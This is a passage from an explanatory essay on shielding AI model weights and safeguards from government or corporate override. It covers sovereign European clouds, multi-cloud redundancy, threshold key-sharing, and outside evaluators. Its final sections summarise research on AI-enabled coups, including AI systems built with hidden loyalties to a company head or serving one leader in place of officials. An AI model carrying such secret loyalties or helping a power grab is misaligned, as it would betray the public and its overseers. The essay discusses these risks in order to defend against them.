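| Who runs the key service | Amazon's European staff | S3NS | Bleu |
| Source of software updates | AWS | Google; S3NS checks them first | Microsoft |

The row on keys is an inference from who operates each cloud. A customer could change that part of the arrangement by bringing an external key.

### Do they escape American orders?

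The best argument for the French clouds is that an American order works only if its recipient can carry it out. If Microsoft received a warrant for a Bleu customer's file, it would have neither the file nor an obvious legal right to demand it. The European Commission's *Case M.10855* (2023), the merger decision that cleared Bleu, found that Microsoft would have no shares, no board seat and no say in Bleu's strategy. The founders told the Commission that Bleu would own and operate the machines itself.

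Bleu also refuses to serve companies outside the EU. Bleu's chief executive, Jean Coumaros, says in Capgemini's *From policy to platform* that expanding into the United States could bring Bleu under the laws it exists to avoid. According to Futurum Group's *S3NS & Sovereignty*, S3NS's managers say that they would reject American requests and that Google cannot reach the data on its own. The French government has told the Assemblée nationale that under SecNumCloud, operators are not subject to the extraterritorial laws of non-EU countries.

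This case seems fairly strong for the power to read. It is much weaker for Amazon's cloud, because Amazon owns the German company. Under the CLOUD Act's test, an American court could ask whether Amazon has "control" of the data through its subsidiary. Shareholders can normally give the managing directors of such a company binding instructions, although the directors can refuse unlawful ones. The directors might well refuse, citing European privacy law, and Amazon could then face penalties in the United States.

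Amazon's governance provides some protection here, but perhaps not much. The cloud has an advisory board of five EU citizens, two of whom AWS describes as unaffiliated with Amazon. AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the managing director who oversees compliance also leads AWS's sales in Germany and central Europe. These people have duties to the German company, but some also have careers at Amazon.

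Putting the machines in the customer's own building does not settle the legal question either. Microsoft's on-site version of Azure can help a customer keep operating, but it leaves the exposure to American law unresolved (Ducellier, 2026, *Microsoft intègre l'IA dans Azure en local*).

Critics of S3NS have focused on Google's influence. A member of the Assemblée nationale warned the French government that the CLOUD Act would apply if Google had de facto control, and asked whether Thales could really audit Google's code. The ownership limits and separate staff largely answer the first point. The second is harder to answer. Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* says S3NS has access to the source code, and Thales' *S3NS announces SecNumCloud qualification for PREMI3NS, its trusted cloud offering* says it quarantines updates before using them, but a hyperscaler's software is enormous,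 and a deliberate flaw can look like an ordinary mistake.

Coumaros says that SecNumCloud requires Bleu to know about and audit all data that passes between its cloud and Microsoft. This should make it hard for an update to send a customer's files abroad unnoticed. An update that weakened an access rule or disabled a log would be harder to catch because it would send nothing out.

A supplier could also stop providing updates. Scaleway's *SecNumCloud* argues that a qualified cloud built on foreign software would then slowly deteriorate, because its operator could not maintain it properly. Scaleway is a French competitor, but the argument is sound. The European Commission thought Microsoft could not pressure Bleu by threatening not to renew its license, because the license was long. But it also called the license "indispensable", and an American export ban could presumably interrupt Microsoft's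 support before the license ended.

The operators have prepared for this to different degrees. Amazon's *AWS unveils new sovereign controls and governance structure* says its European cloud can run indefinitely without a connection to the rest of the world, and that authorized EU residents will have a copy of the source code needed to maintain it. An assessment by Abilian, a French software company, suggests that S3NS could run for a time on a licensed snapshot of Google's software. Keeping such a system secure for years would be much harder than keeping it running.

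Coumaros argues that full independence is impossible, since even Bleu's European rivals use American or Asian hardware and often American virtualization software. He prefers to keep dependence at an acceptable level. That makes sense for a French hospital or power company, but these clouds offer less to the largest AI developers. Bleu serves only French organizations and their European affiliates, and an American developer that rented from S3NS would itself still have to obey American orders.

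### Several clouds at once

A developer could also rent from several hyperscalers, so that losing one does not shut it down. If each of three providers independently has a 5% chance of cutting the developer off in a given year, the chance that all three do so in the same year is 0.05³, or one in 8,000.

However, the independence assumption is doubtful. Defense Secretary Hegseth's attempted ban on business with Anthropic would have applied to Amazon, Google and Microsoft at once. With a 1% chance of an order covering all three, the developer's risk of losing every provider would be slightly over 1%, and renting from a fourth American provider would hardly reduce it.

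The developer also needs spare capacity. To survive the loss of one of *k* equal clouds, it must rent

*k* / (*k* − 1)

times the computing it normally uses. With three clouds that is 50% extra, and with two it is double. Few developers would leave that many AI chips idle, so in practice they would probably shrink or slow their service after a cut-off.

Keeping a full copy of the weights in each cloud also raises the risk of theft. The developer can avoid this by dividing the work, for example by keeping the encrypted weights with one provider, the key server with a second and the logs with a third. No single provider could read the stored weights, and the company running the model could not rewrite the logs. But if either of the first two providers stopped cooperating, the developer could not load its model.

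A developer could divide its main system to protect secrets and keep an encrypted copy elsewhere to protect against interruption. According to Coumaros, some banks are considering Bleu as a backup because they can move there from Azure fairly easily. Bleu and Azure share the technology that makes this move easy, so one flaw in Microsoft's software might affect both.

### Data centers the developer owns

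A developer with its own data center no longer has to trust a cloud provider's hypervisor, identity service or technicians. If nobody else holds the developer's data, any order for it would also have to go directly to the developer, which could contest it.

The state can still give the developer orders or seize its machines. It can also pressure the companies that supply the developer's electricity, network connections and chips. If the developer moved abroad to avoid one government, it would come under another, and it might still need American export licenses for its chips.

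Ownership also concentrates power inside the developer, because its chief executive would control both the model and the machines, as Google's already does with Gemini. It would also accomplish little if the developer kept selling the model through AWS or Azure, with copies of the weights on their servers. Most developers could probably, realistically, use an owned site only as a small, well-guarded place for the key server, the list of approved software and a backup of the weights.

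### Splitting a key among five holders

A developer can go further and make sure that nobody, including its own leaders, can use a key alone. Suppose it divides the key to its encrypted weights among five holders, so that any three can use it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. The key is a number *s*. The developer chooses random numbers *a* and *b*, which define a curve:

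*f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax* + *bx*²

The first holder receives *f*(1), the second *f*(2), and so on. Three points are enough to determine a curve of this type, so three holders together can calculate *f*(0), which is *s*. Two points fit a different curve for every possible value of *s*, so two holders learn nothing about the key. (Real systems use arithmetic with remainders, which makes this strictly true.)

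No country may contain more than two of the five holders, because it could then compel three of them. Two countries could therefore contain at most four holders, so the developer needs at least three countries. It might put two holders in the United States, two in Germany and one in Japan. In general, if *t* of *n* holders must cooperate, the developer needs at least *n* / (*t* − 1) countries, rounded up.

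This arrangement protects the key from any one government acting alone. Any two of those three countries contain at least three holders, so two allied governments could obtain the key. To protect it from any two governments, the developer would have to put the five holders in five different countries.

A holder's location also doesn't reliably show who can put pressure on it. If the Japanese holder were a company with large American operations, the US government might be able to compel it as well as the two American holders, which would give the government the three holders it needs. The developer should therefore count a holder under every government with serious power over it.

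Three refusals block legitimate use too, since only two holders remain. Suppose that each holder independently has a 10% chance of giving in to an improper demand, and a 10% chance of refusing or being unavailable when the developer has a proper one. The developer's choice of threshold then trades one risk for the other:

| Holders needed | Chance that enough give in to an improper demand | Chance that too few help with a proper one |
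|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

These percentages are invented, and holders in the same country would not act independently, but the example shows why a middle threshold is attractive. With a single holder, both risks would be 10%.

The servers running a popular model restart at all hours, so it would be impractical for three people in different time zones to approve each restart. The holders would probably automate their approval, and a program that approves routine requests may also approve a well-disguised theft. The threshold seems better suited to rare decisions, such as adding a new version to the list of software that may receive the weights. Three holders would then have to agree before anyone could run the model without its misuse classifier, but the same rule could delay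 an urgent security fix.

The threshold offers no protection once the weights are decrypted in memory to run the model. The state where the machines are located can seize them or turn them off without any key holder's consent. The scheme also fails if the developer has another copy of the weights encrypted with an ordinary key.

### Outside witnesses

Outsiders who cannot prevent a change may still be able to report it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. The next month, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

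Evaluators inside a developer's company would be well placed to notice if its leaders removed a safeguard for a favored customer. The leaders would have to hide the change from the evaluators, or cut off their access and explain why. The evaluators would probably see much less of what a cloud provider did on its own servers. The developer could ask the provider to admit evaluators too, but as a single customer it may lack the bargaining power.

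Secrecy orders are a more serious limit. A company that receives a secret order may be unable to tell its evaluators, and evaluators who learn of the order officially may have to stay silent too. On classified networks, evaluators would need security clearances, which the government grants and can withdraw. Secrecy can therefore keep evaluators uninformed or silent when they would be most useful, because a government that wants to remove a safeguard quietly has a motive to impose secrecy and often a legal way to do so.

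As a partial answer, the witness could regularly publish a statement that the safeguard is still in place. If the statements stop, readers can infer that the safeguard may no longer be in place. Courts have not clearly settled whether a government can make someone keep publishing a statement that has become false. Silence is also ambiguous, because a witness might stop publishing over a contract dispute or a lost job.

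Public evidence is harder to suppress. A researcher in another country could compare a server's attestation with a public log of approved software, as Apple's design allows, without anyone inside the company breaking the law. This works only if the people who run the modified system still present its attestations to outsiders, which they would have no reason to do on a closed government network.

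### Rules that bind presidents and chief executives

Some safeguards should arguably bind even a country's head of state and the developer's own leaders. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. A coup today requires the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. AI systems could do much of the work of these people and so remove this check.

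The paper describes three ways it could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. The head of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that the military later installs. Or a few senior people could keep the most powerful models to themselves and use them for hacking, weapons development and political strategy.

Ordinary security plans handle these threats badly because they treat the people at the top as the ones who give permission. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI developers adopt and enforce rules against such misuse, check their models for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several parties. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI and to buy critical systems from more than one supplier. Thresholds and outside witnesses could support these rules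 by making it hard for a president or chief executive to remove a safeguard alone.

The main objection is that private limits can escape democratic control, which was also the Pentagon's complaint about a vendor's veto. A threshold could make this worse, because voters did not choose the five key holders, some of whom may be foreign. Three refusals could block something that an elected government is entitled to do. A company's leaders could also present their own political preferences as protection against tyranny.

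This objection is strong against broad limits on how a government may use AI. It seems weaker against a narrow rule that a model must not help anyone cancel an election or use force against a legislature, since no elected leader has a legitimate need for that help. The hard cases are in between. A leader attempting a coup will probably claim legal authority and an emergency, as will a leader facing a real emergency. A safeguard that gives way to every official-looking order would fail to stop the coup, but one that never gives way could obstruct the response to a real emergency.

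A legislature could answer part of the objection by choosing the key holders itself. It might give one share each to a court, a regulator, the governing party, the opposition and the developer. Removing a safeguard would require agreement among institutions that are mostly accountable to the public. But all five holders would be in the same country, so a government that already controlled its courts and regulators could collect the three shares it needed.
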